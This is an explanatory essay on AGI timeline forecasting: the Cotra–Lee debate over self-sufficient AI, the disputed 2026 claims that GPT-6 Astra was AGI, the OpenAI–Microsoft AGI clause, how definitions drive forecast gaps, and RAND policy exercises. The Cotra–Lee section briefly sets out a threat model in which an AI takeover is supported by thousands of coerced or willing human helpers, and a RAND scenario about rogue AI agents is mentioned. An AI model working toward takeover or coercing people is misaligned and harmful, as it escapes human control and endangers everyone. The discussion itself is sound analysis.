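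She had also begun to wonder whether very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. She doubted this would fully work, because projects go better when the people on them understand the whole, and AI still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgment and creativity. She thought full automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double its earlier estimate.

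By August, AI progress on the ordinary tasks on Cotra's list was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme events, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she was sure that none had organized a wedding for 100 guests by itself. Running a laboratory without people seems more like organizing the wedding, since both require reliability and judgment over a long project.

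### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, is more skeptical. His median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. The magazine *Asterisk* brought the two together for *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

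Lee's main reason is that robots spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had written about sidewalk robots that delivered lunches at George Mason University and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doubts they needed a major technical breakthrough. He also cites Waymo, whose self-driving cars now work but will take years to replace most taxis. He would expect 10 to 20 years between a humanoid robot that could do whatever a person can and the 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones he thinks would be needed.

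He doesn't think such a prototype is close. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Human bodies also heal and keep working for decades, while a robot wouldn't be worth buying if it needed a new elbow motor every week.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time from very broad training, and she expects physical skills to follow a similar pattern. If better AI made existing humanoid robots useful, manufacturers would already be producing thousands or tens of thousands a year, and she suggests extrapolating growth from there. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* counts the growth as some evidence but advises caution, because doubling production is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers now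 want humanoids for research or marketing.

Even if robot production grew steadily, the time needed would depend on how many robots were required. If factories made 10,000 in the first year, doubled production every year and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass one million in the seventh year, ten million at the end of the tenth, and 100 million in the fourteenth. At that rate, the millions of robots Cotra speaks of needing could be built within her ten years, but Lee's 100 million could not, and replacing worn-out robots would add to the time.

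Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, or that AI will become good enough at learning to figure it out by trial and error. A chip shortage would give companies a strong reason to automate if labor limits production. Lee isn't sure it does, and thinks most routine factory work is probably automated already.

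He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. This is probably his best argument. Self-sufficient AI can't leave any essential task to people, so its date depends on when the last few percent is automated. An AI population without people wouldn't need its robots to be cheaper than human workers. But Cotra expects companies to build the robots for profit while people are still alive, so cost matters to her forecast even though it isn't in her definition.

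She also answers that AI might not need humanoid robots, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. They also disagree about how quickly AI much smarter than people could invent radically new technology, which can't be resolved by counting robots.

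They disagree less about AI's cognitive abilities. Cotra recalled that Lee had written he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but not enough bodies to use them. Lee also thinks AI could run a whole society by directing willing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could take over their work. Their forecasts for that weaker milestone would differ less, but they would still differ. Cotra asked whether a thousand people might be enough, or at least thousands alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example, when a robot can't finish the job.

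Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoid robots became cheap, reliable and common, even with clumsy hands. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation of any kind stopped spreading through chipmaking and power production. She would also like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people AI still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing helpers could be enough to support an AI takeover, even if the number never reaches zero.

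## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, two leading figures in the industry said that AGI had already arrived, although today's chatbots are clearly not Cotra's self-sufficient AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He said people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He went further in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

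On September 6, Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". He runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

Brockman's claim was more guarded than Huang's. He gave it as a personal opinion, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that he acknowledged to Stratechery that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined never came. Huang's post, as The Next Web (2026) observed, left out the hedge, although he was talking about another company's product.

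### What Huang and Brockman had said in the spring

Huang had already said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had arrived. Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion within the next five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. R&D World reports that his example was an AI agent whose app goes viral and then fades. He saw zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

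That standard has little to do with generality. An AI could meet it with one lucky app and still fail at most office jobs, while most people are generally intelligent and never found a billion-dollar company. The standard also makes the September post puzzling. If Huang still meant the March standard, AGI had arrived about five months before Astra, and he hasn't described a stricter one. According to TechSpot, he had called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call that summer.

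Brockman's earlier statement was more informative. In the spring he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", estimating how close AI had come to AGI, not the probability of it. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and said it would still be uneven in its abilities but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

Astra's results don't clearly show that it can do almost anything. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These tasks may be harder than ordinary office work, so Brockman could still be right about ordinary work.

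### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published its review on September 10. It collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, without choosing one definition, and looked for evidence of whether Astra could pass each test.

Many of the older tests are very different from benchmarks. To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a human. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Nilsson Employment Test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Other proposals try to avoid human tasks altogether. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's universal test generates new interactive environments to measure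 agents of any intelligence level or speed.

The evidence on Astra was patchy. According to Diario TI's summary, the review separates direct results from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. The direct results came from modern benchmarks, including scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify saying that Astra had achieved AGI.

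The lack of a test result does not mean that a model failed. Astra has no body, so a coffee test would measure the robot as much as the model. Results from older models are a reasonable guide to how a newer one will perform, but they can mislead. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz found in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

The review also did not credit Astra with a proof produced by a more capable internal OpenAI model. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced that model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had used Astra to formalize and verify the proof. Anyone who treats OpenAI's systems as one AI can count the proof as evidence of AGI, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

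### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The test that came up most in the argument was a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They bet on it at the end of 2024. They said that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The list includes writing Pulitzer-caliber books, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

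When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, quotes the remark, and one participant comments that Marcus has set the bar quite high. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last of the tasks above, but formalizing one proof doesn't show that a system can do the same for any proof it is given.

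Forrester, the consulting firm that considers Astra barely competent AGI, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the ten-domain definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then judged Astra by tasks that seem to require something closer to superintelligence. The accusation is partly unfair, because the bet is older than the ten-domain definition, but the two standards certainly differ greatly. Hardly any well-educated adult could do eight of the ten tasks, so a system could match such an adult completely and still fail. Passing the test would be strong evidence of AGI, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failing it shows very little about whether a system is AGI.

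### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's favorite evidence was Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model and returns its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The "provider adapter" also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compressed long conversations so the model could reuse earlier work. Both scores are Astra's best across several levels of reasoning. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

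The lower number is the right one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. By that measure, Astra scored far higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That headline goes too far, because the adapter let the model keep its own train of thought but didn't solve any games.

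The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. Someone who lost that memory before every move and had only a notebook to go by would presumably play much worse. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient learners than people, but acknowledges that, by its own measure, Astra is not.

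ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. A system that could learn every human skill should be able to learn these games, but one that learns the games may be hopeless at learning to run a hospital ward. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

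### The other objections

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang clearly does, since he said in the same post that Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. That incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Marcus has a bet on the other side.

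Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his more substantial objection, that Astra had advanced in areas such as programming without showing the general abilities that conventional definitions require. He had made a similar argument earlier that year in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote that claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

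Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A single such failure would disqualify Astra as AGI under Shane Legg's test, but not under a definition that requires success on only most tasks.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it against. Her premise is hard to dispute, but without a stable definition, nobody can deny that Astra is AGI either.

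Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Only the second point is a real objection, since a machine that matched a capable researcher at everything would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from much less reading, a standard that no model trained on most of the internet meets.

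Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with all of them, including Huang. He and Peter Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman without being general, and the first large language models counted as general even though they were clumsy. On this view, AGI existed years before Astra.

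### From September to December

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't settle whether AGI had arrived, because the company abandoned its planned release over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The argument moved on to superintelligence. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The original proof had more than 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. By November 27, according to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, had not yet recognized it.

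Elon Musk responded on November 22 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he didn't say which model he meant. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was judging AI by the best thing it had done, while LeCun was judging it by something it still couldn't do. Both kinds of evidence will keep appearing as long as AI's abilities remain this uneven.

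Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. He still saw a 35% chance that it would not arrive by then, so he did not think it had arrived in September 2026.

### Marking an old forecast

Suppose that in 2021 somebody forecast "AGI by the end of 2026" without defining AGI. In early December 2026, the forecast looks right or wrong depending on what she meant by the term.

| What she meant by AGI | Evidence in late 2026 |
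|---|---|
| A system that handles open-ended tasks through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Arrived by 2023 |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Arrived by 2023 |
| An AI that could build a company briefly worth $1 billion | Arrived, according to Huang |
| Metaculus's weakly general system | Question still open in October |
| Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
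| 100% on the ten-domain score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown; GPT-5 had 57% |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | None achieved as of September, according to Marcus |

The difference affects how good a forecaster she appears to be. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If she gave AGI a 30% chance, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 under a definition that AI has met, and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 under one that it hasn't. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. Without a definition, her admirers and critics can each choose the score that supports their view. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by having a panel decide the outcome using a written definition.

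### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a strong financial reason to settle what AGI meant. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights once AGI existed. The contract became public as evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is nearly the same, but the contract refers to a single "system", so read literally, its definition would not have covered a collection of specialized programs.

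A court would still have struggled to decide when one system had outperformed people at most valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft next tried a financial definition, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The Information later reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were *able* to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

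The profit threshold was harder to check than it sounds. It required the ability to generate the profits, not the profits themselves, so someone would have had to predict future earnings. Profit also depends on competition as well as on intelligence. A very capable AI might earn little if three rivals sold the same thing, and a narrow product might earn a lot if it had no competitors.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let somebody else decide. But the announcement didn't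 specify what standard the panel would apply, and a joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition had not changed.

The panel never had to rule, because OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on April 27, 2026. After seven years, the companies replaced a trigger they couldn't define, the arrival of AGI, with fixed dates. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder reported the same. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), no panel remains to declare AGI, and OpenAI has no duty to announce it.

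By September 2026, whether Astra was AGI no longer affected what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other, so talk of AGI carried less financial risk. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, and its lawyers would have read Brockman's remarks closely.

### Stating the definition first

In June 2026, three months before the claims about Astra, Aguilera Briones proposed that anyone judging whether AGI has arrived should fix the definition before weighing the evidence. The proposal is meant for those who have to work with definitions that others wrote, such as a government deciding whether to use a company's threshold in a law. They would first rate the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. They would then ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify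 this, and who may change it.

Huang's standard from March does badly on those questions. A podcast host suggested it, and Huang, whose company sells AI chips, immediately declared that AI had met it. The 2025 contract does better, because an outside panel would have checked OpenAI's declaration. But the two companies could still change the terms, and did so six months later.

The procedure can't settle which definition is right. Aguilera Briones doesn't expect more evidence about AI to settle that either, because the definitions reflect different views of what matters in intelligence. A company could also follow the procedure and choose a definition that its product already meets, but it would then be making a much smaller claim that others could check. If Brockman had said that Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical player, for example, ARC Prize would have agreed with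 him.

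## How far definitions explain different dates

The forecasts in earlier sections have median dates from 2027 to 2098. Some of this spread arises because forecasters predict different events, and some because they disagree about when the same event will happen.

| Target | Stage | Forecasters | When they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Capability | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 |
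| Weakly general AI system | Capability | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Minimal AGI | Capability | Shane Legg | December 2025 | 2028 |
| Automated coder | Capability | Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Capability | Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| First general AI system | Capability | Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| TED-AI | Capability | Eli Lifland | January 2026 | 2035 |
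| Self-sufficient AI | Capability and deployment | Ajeya Cotra | 2026 | Within ten years |
| Transformative AI | Transformation | Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Capability | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI, as a panel would judge it | Capability, on sale | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; otherwise about 2057 |
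| Self-sufficient AI | Capability and deployment | Timothy B. Lee | 2026 | About 2076 |
| Full automation of labor | Capability | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |

Differences in stage explain little of the spread in this table. Most of the targets are capabilities, and the medians for those targets alone range from 2027 to 2098.

### The same people on different targets

When the same people date two targets, their beliefs stay constant, so any difference must come from the targets or from how the questions were asked. The largest such difference is in the AI Impacts surveys, where the forecast date for full automation of labor was 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence in 2024 and 69 years later in 2023. Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from the wording and order of the questions.

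The other gaps of this kind are only a few years. In January 2026, Lifland expected TED-AI about three years after the automated coder. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Metaculus's two medians are about three years apart, although not exactly the same people answer both questions.

A gap of a few years between two definitions can still be most of the wait for the more demanding one. When Legg gave his forecast, he put minimal AGI two to three years away and full AGI at least twice as far away. In October 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for the general system was more than four times as far away as its date for the weakly general one. The waits for the two dates in the 2024 survey of researchers had about the same ratio.

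### Different people on the same target

Cotra and Lee used the same definition of self-sufficient AI, but their dates were about 40 years apart because they held different beliefs about robots, factories and the pace of invention.

Sarma and colleagues cite another example from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In 2025, its experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They can't have had very different events in mind, because the list of problems is fixed. The only ambiguity is in "AI would solve", since forecasters could differ on whether a proof by a mathematician working with AI would count.

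The largest gap in dates due to different definitions (56 years) and the largest due to different beliefs (about 40 years) are both unusual. The first includes the effects of question wording. The second is between Cotra and Lee, whom *Asterisk* chose for a debate because they disagreed. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together, were only two years apart in their forecasts for the automated coder.

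The effect of a definition on an AGI forecast depends on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be, so no single percentage can describe how much of the disagreement definitions explain. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to automate AI research in 2028 and all work in 2031, while another expects 2040 and 2080. Changing the target from AI research to all work makes the first forecaster's date three years later and the second's 40 years later. The two forecasters differ by 12 years on AI research and by 49 years on all work.

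### Groups that answered different questions

Metaculus users expect the first general AI system in November 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2057. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap of about 27 years does not by itself show that the experts are more skeptical.

How much of the difference comes from the definitions depends on when Metaculus users would expect the institute's version of AGI. If they said 2035, the change of definition would explain about five years of the difference, and the experts' date would still be 22 years later. If they said 2060, the definition would explain about 30 years, and the Metaculus date would be slightly later than the experts'. The published dates fit both cases. Asking a few hundred people, ideally including some from each group, to forecast both versions of AGI would settle most of this.

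Forecasts also depend on when they were made. Early in 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, prepared an episode on why AGI timelines had become longer. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that opinion had reversed by the time he finished the research, mainly because programmers had found that the newest AI agents could complete substantial projects alone. The latest survey of AI researchers is from December 2024, a year before that reversal, so its forecasts would probably differ from the Metaculus forecasts of October 2026 even if the people and the target were the same.

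### What remains after people agree on terms

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They think people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Their conclusion about definitions is a judgment based on published work, not a measurement, but the comparisons above support it.

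In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both can be right only if capable AI takes about 15 years to have a major effect on the labor market. If the researcher expects that effect by 2033, she and the economist disagree by 12 years about the same event. Their original forecasts don't show this disagreement because they are about different events, but asking each of them for both dates would reveal it.

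It is also hard to hold a definition constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the automated coder the same way but have set very different requirements for the length of task it must be able to complete. This is formally a difference in belief about what a system would need to satisfy the definition, but in practice it works much like a difference in definition. Sarma and colleagues mix up two versions of high-level machine intelligence. When they discuss the 69-year gap, they describe the term as AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is the much easier target from Müller and Bostrom's survey.

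They identify three disputes that would remain even if everyone used the same terms:

- *Capability*: whether developers can reach AGI by applying more computing power and data to today's methods, or need fundamentally new ones.
- *Diffusion*: how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society once it existed.
- *Takeoff*: how quickly AI would keep improving after it reached human level at key cognitive tasks.

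The choice of target determines which of these disputes affect the date. The capability dispute affects the date in every row of the table. The diffusion dispute shouldn't affect the date for high-level machine intelligence, because survey respondents were told to ignore adoption, but it could move the date for self-sufficient AI by decades. The takeoff dispute mostly affects the time between milestones, such as from the automated coder to superintelligence. Two people who disagree about both diffusion and takeoff could therefore give the same date for the automated coder but agree on little else in their forecasts.

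Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence about capability will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to do better on benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to unfamiliar problems and long projects.

Wiblin describes a similar dispute about the gap between clean tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and messy ones, such as running a shop. He considers it one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. METR's time horizons come mostly from clean tasks. Even on these, by METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always succeeds at about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle third. Two forecasters could accept these results and the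 same definition of automated AI research, but give dates many years apart because one expects the messy parts to take much longer to automate.

The evidence on diffusion is mixed and somewhat old. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Denmark found that AI had little effect on the labor market through early 2024. Skeptics can take these results as a sign of slow diffusion, while others reply that electricity also had little measurable effect at first. Neither study covers the agents that changed programmers' minds in late 2025.

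The takeoff dispute is partly about definitions. Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If a company's unreleased AI improved very quickly, takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's measure before the AI had any visible effect on the economy.

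### Translating a forecast from one target to another

A forecaster can turn a date for one event into a date for a later one by adding the delay between them. Since the first date and the delay are both uncertain, she needs a probability distribution for each. Adding the two medians can give the wrong median for the later date.

Suppose the first event will happen in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and the second will follow after 1, 2 or 12 years. The three values in each set are equally likely, and the delay doesn't depend on the date of the first event. There are nine equally likely dates for the second event:

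| First event | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 12-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2042 | 2052 |

The median date for the second event is 2040, because four of the nine dates are 2032 or earlier and the fifth is 2040. That is eight years later than 2032, the sum of the median date for the first event (2030) and the median delay (two years).

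The second event happens by 2032 only if the first event isn't late and the delay isn't long. Each has a two-thirds chance, so the chance of both is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%. Either a late first event or a long delay is enough to push the date to 2040 or later. Unlike medians, averages can be added. The average first date (about 2032.7) plus the average delay (5 years) equals the average of the nine results (about 2037.7).

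With more possible values, the calculation is the same for each year *t*:

P(second event by *t*) = sum over all delays *d* of P(delay = *d*) × P(first event by *t* − *d*)

For 2032, this gives (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 0) = 4/9, as before.

The result can change if the delay depends on the first date. If whatever slows AI research also slows AI adoption, the shortest delay might always follow the earliest date and the longest delay the latest. The possible dates would then be 2029, 2032 and 2052, and their median would be 2032, the date given by adding the separate medians. But a late arrival could also shorten the delay, because factories would have had more time to build robots. If the delays were 12 years after 2028, 2 after 2030 and 1 after 2040, the median would be 2040 again.

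The second event may also never happen. Adding a 20% chance of that to the original example lowers the chance of the second event by 2040 from 56% to 44% and moves its median date to 2041. Some targets also have no fixed order. Legg's minimal AGI could come before or after Google DeepMind's Competent AGI, so a translation between them would have to allow for negative delays.

Working backward is riskier. Someone who knew only that the second event had a median date of 2040 and the delay a median of two years might subtract and get 2038 for the first event, whose actual median is 2030.

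The delay is also a forecast, and people disagree about it. Cotra and Lee, for example, disagree about how quickly robots and automation would spread, so converting Lee's forecast with Cotra's delay gives a date that neither of them believes. It is better to ask forecasters for their own delays and how the delays would change if the first event came early or late.

### RAND's exercises with policymakers

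Definitions can also affect people's decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a crisis exercise in which participants advise the American president. The participants first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims that it has crossed a performance threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support.

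Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI, which depended on how they defined it. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. A participant who defined AGI as AI that can do useful office work would have less reason to hurry.

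The exercises belong to a larger series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on a scenario about rogue AI agents, describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Notetakers record the discussion. Afterward, RAND analysts who watched it pick out the issues on which the decisions seemed to depend.

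This format is good for finding out what worries experienced people, but it can't isolate the effect of a definition. RAND selects participants for their careers and knowledge, and in Two Moonshots they brought their own definitions of AGI. Someone who already favored confronting China may have been more likely to think of AGI as a decisive weapon. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice also varied with what worried them most. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

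Rich Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction. By the time the Two Moonshots report came out, the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios. A few more exercises could directly test the effect of definitions. RAND could randomly assign participants to groups and give every group the same crisis. Half of the groups would receive a written definition of AGI as a system that is as capable as a competent office worker, and the other half would receive a definition of AGI as a system that beats the best experts at everything.

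## How many categories a forecast should use

The earlier sections alone include more than thirty versions of AGI, or milestones on the way to it, that researchers and companies have proposed. Nobody could keep a forecast of each one up to date. Zach Stein-Perlman considered many candidates for a forecasting target and admitted that he had no answer. A forecaster still has to choose how many targets to use, and there are good arguments for using only one.

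### The case for one concept

A single date is easy to pass on. A minister can remember "AGI around 2035" after a short briefing, but not twelve medians. A rough date is also enough for some decisions. *Consequences of AI timelines*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the question of how much to discount projects whose benefits come late. A foundation choosing between training students and hiring experienced researchers mainly needs to know whether it has about five years or about thirty. Other decisions don't depend on a date. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

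Keeping one concept for a long time also lets people compare old forecasts with new ones. Past predictions show signs of a *moving horizon*, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though Sarma and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a small dataset. If forecasters in 1990 predicted AGI in 2010, and forecasters in 2010 predicted it in 2030, a reader should wonder whether forecasters in 2030 will predict it in 2050. But she can only identify this pattern if both groups meant the same thing by AGI, since a change in definition could also explain the later date.

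Pooling forecasts also works better with one target, because when many people forecast the same event, some of their errors cancel out in the average. If 2,000 forecasters split equally among ten targets, each average rests on 200 answers and has about three times as large a sampling error as it would with one target. Readers who only want to know the direction of opinion hardly need ten targets, because forecasts have moved earlier under all the main definitions.

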